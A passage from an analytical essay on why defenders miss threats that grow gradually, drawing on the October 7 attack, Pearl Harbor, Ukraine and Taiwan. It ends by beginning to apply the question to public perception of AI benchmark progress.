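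The existing experiments also involve little danger and short periods. Participants could lose at most $5 by approving a bad estimate of the pennies, and the steps took place within a single session. Real danger might keep people more alert, but over two years of exercises, officers have far more time to forget how the buildup began, and some who saw the beginning will have left.

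## Hamas training before the October 7, 2023 attack

Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, prepared for more than a year to invade southern Israel and did much of its training within sight of Israeli cameras. On October 7, 2023, several thousand of its fighters crossed the border in more than 100 places and killed about 1,200 people. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this case involved a real danger, which grew for months in front of people who had strong reasons to care about it.

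### The plan and the rehearsals

Israeli intelligence found a conceptual version of the invasion plan in 2018, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. It obtained a detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in the spring of 2022. According to the political scientist Janice Gross Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In*, the plan called for a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border fence, and gunmen on motorcycles and paragliders who would seize bases and villages and take hostages.

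Israel's Gaza Division, which guarded the border, wrote that Hamas's plan described a raid of unprecedented scope. But it called the document a "compass" for Hamas's future ambitions, The Jerusalem Post reports. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to decide what forces to build. The Israeli military's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. In a Southern Command document from that November, one page out of about 60 covered the possibility of a large above-ground assault.

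In July 2023, Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, reported an exercise that closely matched the plan. One of its analysts wrote that this was "a plan designed to start a war" and more than a raid on a village, according to The Washington Times (2023). A colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed the warning.

The Los Angeles Times' *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023) describes a two-minute video that Hamas posted on September 12 of an exercise called "Strong Pillar". Fighters blew up a replica of the border gate, drove through in pickup trucks and moved from building to building in a full-scale model of an Israeli town. They also destroyed mock-ups of the fence's concrete towers and a communications antenna.

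The military's lookouts, young women who watched the border on screens, also saw changes. Stein recounts that one said afterwards that Hamas had flown drones every day in the last couple of months before the attack, sometimes within 300 meters of the fence. About six weeks before the attack, the lookouts saw that Hamas had built an exact replica of an Israeli armed observation post and was practicing drone strikes on it. On September 19, the Gaza Division distributed a report on Hamas units rehearsing raids and learning to hold captives. JNS's *IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity* says that the report put the expected number of captives at 200 or more.

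### The September alert and the warning email

Israel did go on alert once that month. According to Stein, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited attack around Yom Kippur (September 24–25) was so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent more infantry battalions to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. When no attack came, commanders in the south concluded that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had seen the preparations and backed down, and they became more confident in deterrence. The military denies that it received warnings at that time or considered a first strike.

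At about the same time, "red teams" that Southern Command had set up to question its assumptions delivered their first conclusions, which largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want to escalate.

In late September or early October, someone in the military wrote an email warning that Hamas already had forces trained to carry out Jericho Wall. Stein attributes it to a lookout. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, attribute it to "V", a sergeant in Unit 8200. The sergeant is the more likely author, because the email compares the training with a secret plan that lookouts had probably never read. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* also describes similar warnings from a noncommissioned officer in Unit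 8200. (It calls her "W.", but V and W can stand for the same Hebrew letter.)

The division's intelligence officer told her the scenario was "completely imaginary". When she contacted the division again at the end of September, he put off the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot, which ended the evening before the attack. Stein cites a Haaretz report that the army ignored a lookout's warning of "unusual" Hamas training near the border days before the attack.

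### The last night

The military's inquiry found that at least five warning signs reached intelligence officers and Southern Command on the night of October 6–7. In *October 7*, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report more details, which the military censor cleared for publication in November 2026. Dozens of phones with Israeli SIM cards were switched on in Gaza. Rocket units moved in unusual ways, anti-tank forces changed their deployment, and senior Hamas figures behaved suspiciously. Israeli intelligence also detected Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, entering a tunnel prepared as an emergency shelter.

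The timeline below combines Stein's account with Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, IsraelInfo's *Новые свидетельства*, JNS, and another Ynetnews report on what the prime minister's office knew.

| Time | Events on the Israeli side |
|---|---|
| Friday, October 6 | The border is unusually quiet, after a summer of Friday riots |
| About 11 p.m. | A report arrives that a known Hamas commander may be preparing a raid. A Unit 8200 collection system breaks down |
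| 11:30 p.m. | Intelligence detects unusual activity by senior Hamas figures |
| About midnight | Intelligence detects the SIM cards. Senior officers confer by telephone and decide that Hamas is holding an exercise |
| 2:30 a.m. | Information arrives that Hamas is preparing rocket launch sites |
| About 3 a.m. | The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and the head of the Shin Bet security service join a second consultation |
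| 3:17 a.m. | An intelligence memorandum says that Hamas is not interested in escalation |
| About 4 a.m. | The prime minister's intelligence aide hears about the SIM cards, and that Hamas ran similar tests the year before |
| 5 a.m. | The Unit 8200 system works again |
| About 6:30 a.m. | The attack begins |

Officers had an explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before without an attack. They also thought Hamas might be afraid because details had leaked from a cabinet meeting about possibly assassinating its leaders in Gaza, which could explain why Deif went underground. As a precaution, commanders reinforced the south with teams trained to deal with small raids, but they did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died in the fighting on October 7.

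Stein and JNS report hundreds of SIM cards, while the military's inquiry reports dozens. The lower figure is more credible, partly because Baruch (2026), in *נחשפו שני סימנים נוספים לפני טבח 7 באוקטובר*, gives an exact number, 45, that the censor had cleared. The higher figure may come from the inquiry's separate mention of hundreds of communication devices that became active that night and during the attack.

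Bergman and Robovitch's *בדיעבד, אתה מבין כמה הרגע הזה היה מטורף* (2026), a Hebrew-language investigation of Hamas's deception, reports that about 100 SIM cards switched on in Gaza on Yom Kippur in 2022. If that count and the one for the night before the attack are both right, the signal that night was only about half as large as one that had proved harmless a year earlier, so officers who looked only at the SIM cards would have seen no growth.

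### Inquiries and witnesses

When the military published its main inquiries in early 2025, Ynetnews wrote that a state commission of inquiry was "nowhere in sight". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had refused to set one up during the war. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the quality of the military's inquiries, and another led by Roni Numa examined how officers had handled Jericho Wall. Numa's panel had no authority to investigate politicians.

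As a result, much of the evidence about political leaders comes from the press and the leaders themselves. According to Haaretz, the president of the United Arab Emirates warned Netanyahu ten days before the attack that Sinwar was planning an operation. Netanyahu denies it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *UAE warned Netanyahu of major Hamas operation days before Oct. 7 attack* (2026). Ynetnews' *Egypt spy chief flew to Israel 11 days before Oct. 7* (2026) describes a similar warning from Egypt, which Netanyahu's office also denies receiving. Egypt's reported message gave no date or plan of attack, so even if both warnings were real, they may have added little to what the sergeant had already told the Gaza Division.

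Netanyahu has published his own 55-page account. Bergman and Robovitch (2026), in *המסמך שפרסם נתניהו עמוס בשקרים וסילופים*, dispute many of its claims and say that Jericho Wall did reach him. Stein says that no report of the 2022 plan reached the prime minister. Both could be true if he saw only the 2018 version, which Ynetnews says came to his attention that year.

Nearly every witness has something to gain from how the attack is explained. Officers look better if Hamas's deception was brilliant or if politicians set the policy, and politicians look better if officers kept Hamas's plan from them. The surviving lookouts lost friends that day, and may remember the drones more vividly now that they know their purpose. Emails, reports and memoranda from before the attack are better evidence because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen.

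Even those documents give a misleading picture if investigators select only the ones that turned out to be right. Judging how good the sergeant's warning was would require knowing how often people in similar posts had sent equally alarming emails about attacks that never came. The published findings do not include that count.

### What commanders believed

Prior belief explains more of this record than any of the other four explanations. Intelligence officers in the Gaza Division said there was "no chance" that Hamas could carry out a major ground attack, according to a Haaretz investigation that Stein cites. The head of Southern Command, Eliezer Toledano, reportedly dismissed the idea of thousands of fighters rushing into Israel because he thought the fence and its guns would stop them. In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen attackers breached an earlier version of the fence and got so far that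 the general in charge stopped the exercise. The military apparently never tested the new fence that way.

Commanders were more confident that Hamas was incapable of a large attack than that it wanted peace. In September, some of them expected a raid and wanted to strike first, and on the night before the attack they again prepared for a small raid. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for an attack without warning involved several dozen fighters at six to eight points. Officers dismissed a Hamas plan involving thousands of fighters as aspirational because it did not fit that scenario.

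Some senior officers who reviewed the Jericho Wall plan in the year before the war did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. They probably shared the general view that the plan was only a framework. If so, repetition cannot explain their view, because the plan was new to them.

The main evidence that Hamas was deterred was that it had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. This was weak evidence, because Hamas would also have stayed out if it was saving its strength for a larger attack. The intelligence services were also less united than the Gaza Division's certainty suggests. Bergman and Robovitch report that the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, had concluded that Hamas was not deterred.

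The belief also reduced the evidence that could have corrected it. Stein reports that in 2023 the military moved people and equipment away from studying the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders, leaving only three junior staff in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year before the attack, according to a New York Times report that JNS cites. The scholars who blame surprise on a lack of good intelligence are therefore partly right about the night before the attack, but earlier decisions largely caused that lack.

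### The record of false alarms

Earlier false alarms are the second most important explanation. *The signs were there* (Israel Hayom, 2024) reports that the Shin Bet had seen Israeli SIM cards switch on in Gaza before, including at Passover in 2022. No attack had followed, so it would have been normal for an officer to expect the same in October 2023.

The earlier calculation for harmless signals shows how far that inference could reasonably go. With an even prior and two harmless activations, at Passover and on Yom Kippur in 2022, the chance that the third is real is 1/4. As-Sabeel's *هكذا خدعت حماس الاحتلال قبيل "طوفان الأقصى"* (2026) cites the Haaretz journalist Amos Harel for a higher count of 13 "false alarms". If these were all signals of the same kind, the chance would be 1/15, as in the border example. If the count mixes SIM cards, drills and general alerts, the formula does not apply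 to it. The argument here does not rely on that count.

Even a one in 15 chance of an attack would have justified some action. Suppose that waking the battalions on the border would have saved 100 of the roughly 1,200 people who died. At those odds, waking them would have saved between six and seven lives on average, and several hundred soldiers would have had a bad night. The precedents could make it reasonable to doubt that an attack was coming, but they could not by themselves justify letting the soldiers sleep.

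The officers had two other reasons to think inaction was sensible. They feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel had detected its secret activity, and that they would then lose an intelligence source. The inquiry later concluded that they could have improved readiness without that risk. They also expected a small raid at worst. If an alert could save only ten lives, the same calculation gives an average of less than one life saved. Even an officer who judged the probability correctly could therefore misapply the cost-loss rule, because believing that Hamas was weak made the avoidable loss look too small.

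Investigators concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out its attack plan at least twice, around Passover and Independence Day in 2022 and 2023. Neither the Shin Bet nor Military Intelligence realized this at the time. The SIM cards activated at Passover in 2022 may have been part of a real attack that Hamas called off, though no published evidence links them. If officers had known of such a link and counted that activation as real, the same formula would have given a probability of 1/2, instead of 1/4, that the next activation was real.

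A similar doubt applies to the September alert. If Sinwar postponed an attack because he saw the reinforcements, the alert was a success. Stein points out that there is no independent confirmation of this, but Ynetnews' *What we've learned* reports that Hamas postponed its planned attack in 2023 after Halevi spent the Passover meal with troops at a base. Commanders believed that the reinforcements had deterred Sinwar in September. That belief should have made them more worried once the reinforcements left, but they took the quiet as proof that deterrence was working without the extra troops.

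Misses can also change behavior. Shortly before October 7, the chief of staff's office let Halevi sleep after a vague report that Hezbollah would assassinate Moshe Ya'alon, a former defense minister. Hours later, a bomb went off in a park. According to *The reason Herzi Halevi was called on the night of Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026), this miss is apparently why the office called him on the night before the attack. But the officers on the call still required strong evidence before they would alert the troops.

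### Moving standards, habituation and unnoticed change

A shifting baseline probably contributed, though less than belief and false alarms did. Officers compared the signs on the night before the attack with what had happened in recent weeks, months and years, when Hamas had already been training for it. They had also lost part of the history, as happens with generational amnesia in fishing communities, although Israel's own files still contained it. When Halevi first visited Southern Command as chief of staff, in January 2023, nobody told him about Jericho Wall, although he had once led both that command and Military Intelligence. People familiar with Numa's inquiry said that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years.

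However, commanders' worst-case scenario remained an attack by several dozen fighters. It should have grown if they had adjusted their idea of a normal threat to match what Hamas was rehearsing. They came to regard large drills as routine without concluding that Hamas could carry out a large attack.

Habituation ranks fourth. Stein says that from early 2023 Hamas fighters repeatedly and openly approached the fence to desensitize the people watching it. Other evidence suggests that Hamas wanted this effect. Bergman and Robovitch describe a deception plan from 2016 and deliberately noisy training that Israelis took for showing off. To Manifesto (2026), relaying a Jerusalem Post report, describes a Hamas document called "Building a Strategic Deception Plan", dated September 13, 2022, three weeks before the 100 SIM cards switched on.

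An intention to desensitize the watchers does not show that they became desensitized. The lookouts saw the approaches to the fence more often than anyone, so habituation should have affected them most. Yet they repeatedly reported the changes and by their own account became more alarmed, which looks more like sensitization. Some mid-ranking officers did stop giving warnings, but one said they had given up because nobody wanted to listen. Someone who stops for that reason can still be just as worried about the danger.

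The senior officers do not appear to have been habituated either. They held two consultations about the SIM cards in the middle of the night, which would be unlikely if they had stopped responding to such signals. Habituation also does not easily explain the reaction to the quiet of October 6. In Sokolov's theory, the brain compares each event with a model of earlier ones, so the absence of the usual Friday riot should have attracted attention. Instead, one intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report, and some commanders used the calm to leave the area. A belief that Hamas was deterred could explain this, since it would have given them little reason to investigate a quiet border.

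Change blindness is the weakest explanation here, because the lookouts noticed the drones and the replica post, and the sergeant noticed that the drills matched the plan. She could compare each drill with a fixed document, which gave her an advantage over anyone comparing it with the previous drill. Turgeman's panel found that the military had not fully dealt with important changes during the final year, including better rocket artillery, explosive drones and equipment for breaching the fence, but somebody had detected those changes, so the failure was in responding to them.

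On the night before the attack, no one person had all the information, which for an organization is close to not noticing. Some officers received only fragments, and the head of the air force was not briefed. Israel National News cites a report that Unit 8200 staff learned on October 6, the eve of a holiday, of unusual weapons activity in northern Gaza but emailed the information instead of telephoning.

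Considering the signs together would have made an attack seem more likely. Suppose an officer gave an attack a 1 percent chance that night, and each of the five signs was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. If the signs were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 24 percent. But an exercise or a fear of assassination could produce several of them at once, so they were not independent and the right figure was lower. It was still probably well above what an officer would get by explaining away each sign before considering the next. The inquiry concluded that an alert would have been likely if one authority had seen all the information.

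### Stein's political explanation

Stein argues that psychology can explain how a belief becomes fixed but not which beliefs leaders will defend. The government that took office in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose priority was expanding Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The government saw a quiet Hamas as useful because division among Palestinians made an independent Palestinian state less likely. Netanyahu and his partners therefore had no incentive to question officers who said that Hamas was deterred.

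Netanyahu was less willing to accept intelligence that conflicted with his plans. In March and July 2023, the head of research at Military Intelligence warned him that the conflict over the government's judicial reform was making Israel look weak to Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas. The head of the Shin Bet told him in July that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated. A retired senior official told Stein that Netanyahu had also let it be known that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war.

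The argument is strongest on troop deployment. By Stein's count, 21 or 22 battalions were in the West Bank on October 7, while a dozen tanks and 400 combat soldiers guarded the Gaza border. Shortly before the attack, the army had also moved two companies from Southern Command's reserve to the West Bank. With a larger force on the Gaza border, the same intelligence failure would probably have led to fewer deaths.

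Politics is a weaker explanation for why officers misread Hamas. They dismissed Jericho Wall in the spring of 2022, months before the government in power during the attack took office. The intelligence services themselves had proposed letting Qatari money into Gaza to keep it calm, a policy that began in 2018. On the night before the attack, officers reached their conclusions without consulting the prime minister. Stein claims only that politicians and the officers' beliefs reinforced each other, not that politicians caused those beliefs, and the evidence supports this. Politics probably affected how badly the surprise hurt Israel more than false alarms did, but it probably contributed less to the surprise itself than prior belief did.

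The sources also conflict on whether the judicial dispute encouraged the attack. Minutes of secret Hamas meetings, cited by Stein, list Israel's internal situation among the reasons for acting. The Israeli review described by Ynetnews found that the decision to attack was unrelated to the protests. Hamas nearly attacked in 2022, before the reform, so the dispute cannot explain why Hamas wanted to attack, though it may have influenced the timing.

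Stein contrasts Netanyahu with Israel's leaders in 1973, who repeatedly asked their intelligence chiefs whether they were sure but were still surprised by the war. The head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, told them that a secret listening system in Egypt had picked up nothing, without saying that it was switched off. Israeli officers in 2023 knew that Egypt had used exercises to hide its preparations for the 1973 war, but they still took Hamas's preparations for an exercise. If Netanyahu had asked harder questions, he might have learned how little recent information the officers had about Hamas's intentions. But officers who sincerely believed that a large attack was impossible could also have honestly reassured him.

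## Pearl Harbor, Ukraine and Taiwan as further tests

Israel had watched enemy exercises before the surprise attacks of both 1973 and 2023. Scholars study these two cases because they ended in surprise, so the cases cannot show that exercises make surprise more likely. Suppose 40 of 50 attacks followed a series of harmless exercises, and half the defenders failed to prepare, whether or not there had been exercises. Then 20 of the 25 failures would have followed exercises. Someone who read only about the failures might conclude that exercises lull defenders, although in this example they make no difference.

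Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) note in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that the literature on intelligence failure is large and growing, while there are few studies of success. Some successful warnings probably never become public.

Ukraine is a better test because several governments watched the same Russian build-up and disagreed about it. Taiwan has watched Chinese military flights for years without an invasion. Pearl Harbor is another failure, but still a useful test because nobody in Hawaii had watched the attacking force grow.

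### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, and Washington usually knew what Japan's diplomats would do next. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She explained it by distinguishing *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the much larger amount of evidence that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards because everyone then knows what they pointed to.

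Much of the noise pointed to other plausible dangers. According to *Uncertain Oracle*, a US Army history, decoded messages suggested an attack in Southeast Asia, coast watchers saw Japanese troops moving to Manchuria, and reports in Hawaii pointed to an attack on the Soviet Union. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once.

Hawaii had also had earlier alerts. In June 1940 the army there prepared for a raid from across the Pacific and stood down some weeks later when no attack came. After a new warning from Washington in late November 1941, the army's commander ordered an alert against sabotage only. His men parked their planes close together to guard them more easily, which also made them easier to bomb.

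The clearest sign of a possible cry-wolf effect is how Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, responded to a submarine report on the morning of December 7. A destroyer reported attacking a submarine off the harbor entrance about an hour before the first bombs fell, and Kimmel waited for confirmation. He later testified that there had been a handful of reported submarine contacts in the five weeks or so before the attack, none of them confirmed. If there had been five earlier reports and all were false, the even prior used earlier for false alarms would still give a 1/7 chance that the next one was real. Doubt was reasonable at those odds, but the risk was high enough to justify waking the gun crews.

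Alert fatigue is secondary in Wohlstetter's explanation. Her book has a chapter of about 100 pages called "Noise in Honolulu", and she mainly argues that people had to find the right answer among many wrong ones. Officers who had never heard a false alarm would have found this just as hard. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blames a "poverty of expectations", meaning that planners concentrated on a few familiar dangers. His explanation has more to do with prior belief than with recalibration.

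### Two build-ups on Ukraine's border

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops along Ukraine's border and in occupied Crimea, supposedly for exercises. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on more than 100 interviews, reports that US intelligence suggested Vladimir Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden was alarmed enough to call him and propose a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that the exercises were over. A second build-up began in September, and Russia invaded on February 24, 2022.

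The United States and Britain warned of a Russian invasion from the autumn of 2021 on. French and German intelligence and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, doubted it almost until it began. All of them had seen the spring build-up, so that experience alone cannot explain why they disagreed. The Americans had raised an alarm in April that seemed to come to nothing, yet they warned again.

Doubt did not increase with closeness to Russia either. Estonia, which borders Russia, judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. Poland, also a neighbor and usually suspicious of Moscow, was unconvinced until the last two weeks before the invasion. Ukrainians also disagreed among themselves. The army's commander wanted martial law so that he could move troops, and some military intelligence officers rented safe houses under cover of a training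 exercise, while Zelensky thought Putin was bluffing.

### Evidence and belief among the warners and doubters

The second build-up differed from the first in ways that a troop count would not show. According to the defense intelligence company Janes (2021), trains had carried equipment by day to vast camps in the spring. In the autumn, many trains traveled at night, and the equipment went to smaller camps. Janes also noticed large quantities of air defense missiles at a training ground where nobody practiced firing them.

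Russia also made preparations that a bluff would probably not have included. Gustafson and colleagues report that units stayed in Belarus with large ammunition stockpiles after an exercise there, and that Russia moved blood supplies toward the border. By January 2022 the Americans also had details of a planned landing at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, and of lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute.

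The doubters did not see this evidence in full. To protect their sources, the Americans and British often hid where the most sensitive intelligence came from, and one European foreign minister recalled being told, "You have to take our word for it." But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not think they had held back anything that would have changed minds. The French ambassador in Kyiv said that France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. A British official said that the British had started by asking why Putin wouldn't invade, while the doubters had started by asking why he would.

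Prior belief therefore seems to have mattered more than access to secrets, although the people quoted had reasons to defend their own conduct. The doubters were also partly right. They thought the Russian force was too small to hold Ukraine and that an invasion would be ruinously expensive, while the Americans and British mistakenly expected Kyiv to fall quickly. But the doubters wrongly assumed that Putin saw the costs as they did.

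Reasoned distrust also contributed, as several European officials remembered the false intelligence that the United States and Britain had used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. More recent warnings had named the wrong dates, including January 20 and February 16. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the Americans and British had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. However, a warning that names a date eight days too early is much better evidence than a warning of an attack that never comes, so counting both as false alarms would make a source look less reliable than it is.

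### The spring build-up as a reason for doubt

Ukrainian officials cited the spring episode. In January 2022 the defense minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said Russia had about 110,000 ground troops near Ukraine and the figures were the same as in the spring, according to Ukrinform's *Reznikov*. On January 28, Zelensky told foreign reporters the situation was "not worse" than the year before, according to the live translation on CNN's *Connect the World* (2022).

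In April 2021 the US secretary of state called the build-up the largest on Ukraine's borders since 2014. Nine months later the baseline had shifted, and officials were judging the next build-up against a force of that size. They may also have remembered the spring force as larger than it was. Gustafson and colleagues cite Ukrainian sources who put it at no more than 80,000, which would make the January force more than a third larger, but the two counts may cover different areas or kinds of troops.

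Sim Tack, an outside analyst, made a more careful version of the argument a month before the invasion. In Clingendael Spectator's *Misreading signs of Putin’s war preparation in Ukraine* (2022), Tack noted that Russian deployments in November and December had stayed below the spring peak. Compared with the period before April, Tack found only three brigades' worth of additional equipment inside Russia. Tack acknowledged that the situation had changed drastically when troops moved into Belarus in January. But since the autumn deployments had not looked like preparations for war, Tack thought the January ones were more likely a response to the tension and a bargaining tool. This reasoning fits well with Jervis's proposal about evidence that arrives in pieces, because Tack dismissed the second piece partly on the grounds that the first had already been dismissed.

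Habituation fits less well. On December 3, when Reznikov put the force at more than 94,000, he warned of a possible "large-scale escalation" in late January, according to PBS's *Ukraine says Russia amassed over 94,000 troops at border* (2021). Having seen the spring build-up had not stopped him from reacting to the next one. He became more reassuring as the force grew and the predicted date approached. (He did speak of a "habituation effect", but he meant other countries' fading interest in the war in eastern Ukraine.)

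Fear of panic better explains the change of tone. Zelensky complained that talk of war was driving money out of the country, and Gustafson and colleagues give an estimated cost of more than $15 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, a leader who expects an alarm to cost that much should require stronger evidence before raising it. He also has a motive to mention the spring in public, whatever he thinks in private. But Zelensky's doubts seem to have been sincere. Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message in which a Chechen commander said his men would soon be in Kyiv, and a well-informed source told the Taipei Times that Zelensky heard it and remained unconvinced.

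The spring build-up was a weak reason for doubt. With an even prior, one harmless build-up lowers the chance that the next is real only from 1/2 to 1/3. The spring build-up may also have been the first stage of a single long preparation, which Ukraine mistook for a false alarm. Zelensky said that the Russian troops had taken a few steps back in 2021 and then returned. Janes concluded that the autumn build-up was a continuation of the spring one, because many of the units had never left.

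### Chinese flights around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's defense ministry has published reports of Chinese military aircraft since September 2020. Some counts include only aircraft that enter Taiwan's air defense identification zone, an area outside national airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. Others include every aircraft detected around the island.

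The table's figures for zone entries come from ASPI's *China's military coercion of Taiwan* up to 2024 and from Militarnyi's *China Achieved Record Military Presence in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* for 2025. The wider count up to 2025 comes from a report by Taiwan's ruling party in Taipei Times (2026). The 2026 figures come from Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*.

| Year | Flights into the zone | Flights in the wider count |
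|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 380 |
| 2021 | 972 | 960 |
| 2022 | 1,738 | 1,738 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,615 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 5,709 |
| January–November 2026 | – | 2,558 |

The wider count of flights nearly tripled in 2023, probably because the counting method changed. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are almost the same as the zone entries, so the party apparently switched to counting all aircraft in 2023. Zone entries fell slightly that year. The size of the 2025 increase is also uncertain, because Militarnyi reports 22.4 percent, while the figures in the table imply 4 percent.

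China has also held large exercises around the island. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, describe the one of December 29–31, 2025, as the fifth and most significant round since the US politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Then activity fell. China held no large drills around Taiwan in the first half of 2026, for the first time since 2022, and the number of flights more than halved from a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*. (The PLA is China's military.)

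Whether Taiwan's situation now looks calm depends on what it is compared with. In November 2026, 202 aircraft entered the zone, about a third below the monthly average for 2025 but two and a half times the average for 2021. The busiest day of 2026 fell in that month, with 49 aircraft, compared with 130 on the first day of the December 2025 exercise. Connell's update compares the month's total of 294 flights, the highest of 2026, with 402 in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024, so readers can see that the highest total of 2026 was low by recent standards.

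Flights are also only one indicator, and an observer who tracked nothing else would have underestimated the pressure. Zhang reports that China increased its coast guard patrols as it cut its flights, and in November 2026 the average number of Chinese warships was the highest of the year.

### Warning time and thresholds in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense warns in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) that frequent Chinese operations leave Taiwan less warning and less time to react, and raise the risk that training will turn into exercises and exercises into war. Chung (2026) reports in *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* that Taiwan's military began a drill in June 2026 to practice rapid deployment in a crisis.

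This loss of time can occur even if observers have not become numb or changed in any other way. If aircraft and ships are near the island almost every day, an attacker needs fewer visible preparations, and an ordinary day looks more like the eve of an attack. This regular activity lowers sensitivity (d′), as Egypt's exercises did before the 1973 war.

Taiwan did raise one threshold, for scrambling jets, but it kept tracking incursions. In March 2021 a deputy defense minister told parliament that the air force had at first sent up jets for every incursion, but that constant scrambles were wearing down its forces, so Taiwan now mainly tracked the aircraft with ground-based missile units.

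There is little sign that the ministry has stopped paying attention. It issued a press release for each of the four joint combat patrols that China flew in November 2026, although China had been flying them several times a month for more than a year. In October the ministry was still watching for large exercises as their usual season approached, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026). The press still reacts too, and a rise in Chinese activity that autumn made major headlines, although Yang (2026) concludes in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* that it was probably several overlapping operations and not one coordinated exercise.

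None of this shows whether the Taiwanese public has become numb to the flights or how Taiwan would respond to a real attack. Measuring numbness would require a survey with the same question every year. Without an invasion there are no hits or misses to count, so the case is evidence of adaptation but not of failure.

### The three cases on the same questions

| Question | Pearl Harbor | Doubters about Ukraine | Taiwan |
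|---|---|---|---|
| Did observers see the threat grow? | No, the attacking fleet stayed hidden | Yes | Yes, in published counts |
| Did their standard of normal move? | Little sign of it | Yes in Kyiv, no clear sign in Paris or Berlin | Partly, since a low month in 2026 would have been high in 2021 |
| Did they raise the threshold for acting? | Possibly, for submarine reports | Probably, in Kyiv, for fear of panic | Yes for sending up jets, with no sign of it for war |
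| Did prior belief decide the outcome? | Largely | Largely | Unknown, because no attack has come |

Repeated exposure is a poor predictor of failure in these cases. Hawaii's defenders failed without having seen a build-up. In Ukraine's case, some observers of the build-up correctly warned of an invasion while others persistently doubted it. French and German officials were among the doubters, but their recorded explanations don't show them relying on the spring precedent. A moving standard probably made doubt easier to defend in Kyiv, but Zelensky's belief that an invasion would be irrational might have been enough to sustain his doubt without it.

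Three cases cannot rule out a moderate effect. A proper test would list every build-up in some period, including those that ended peacefully, and compare how often defenders failed to prepare for attacks that followed harmless exercises with how often they failed to prepare for other attacks. If such exercises raised the failure rate from 40 to 60 percent, researchers would need nearly 100 attacks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and few lists of surprise attacks are close to that long.

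## Perception of AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence is public, whereas an army might hide a build-up. Companies usually publish test scores when they release a new model, so anyone interested can track the progress in numbers, as the Taiwanese press tracks Chinese flights. The progress may also not lead to anything like an attack. Many people hope it will speed up, and someone who sees it clearly may have no reason to be alarmed.

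A calm reaction is therefore weak evidence of dulled perception. Direct evidence would compare what people think AI can do with what it can do. The surveys described below instead asked mostly how people feel about AI or what they expect it to do to jobs and society, so much of the case for dulled perception rests on analogy with the laboratory and military evidence.

### Scores on unchanged tests

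*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI can do. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

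In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for a model the company released in November 2026. Those rates correspond to about 6 and about 95 of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring.

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version, in which the player must work out the goal of an unfamiliar game.

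| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% |

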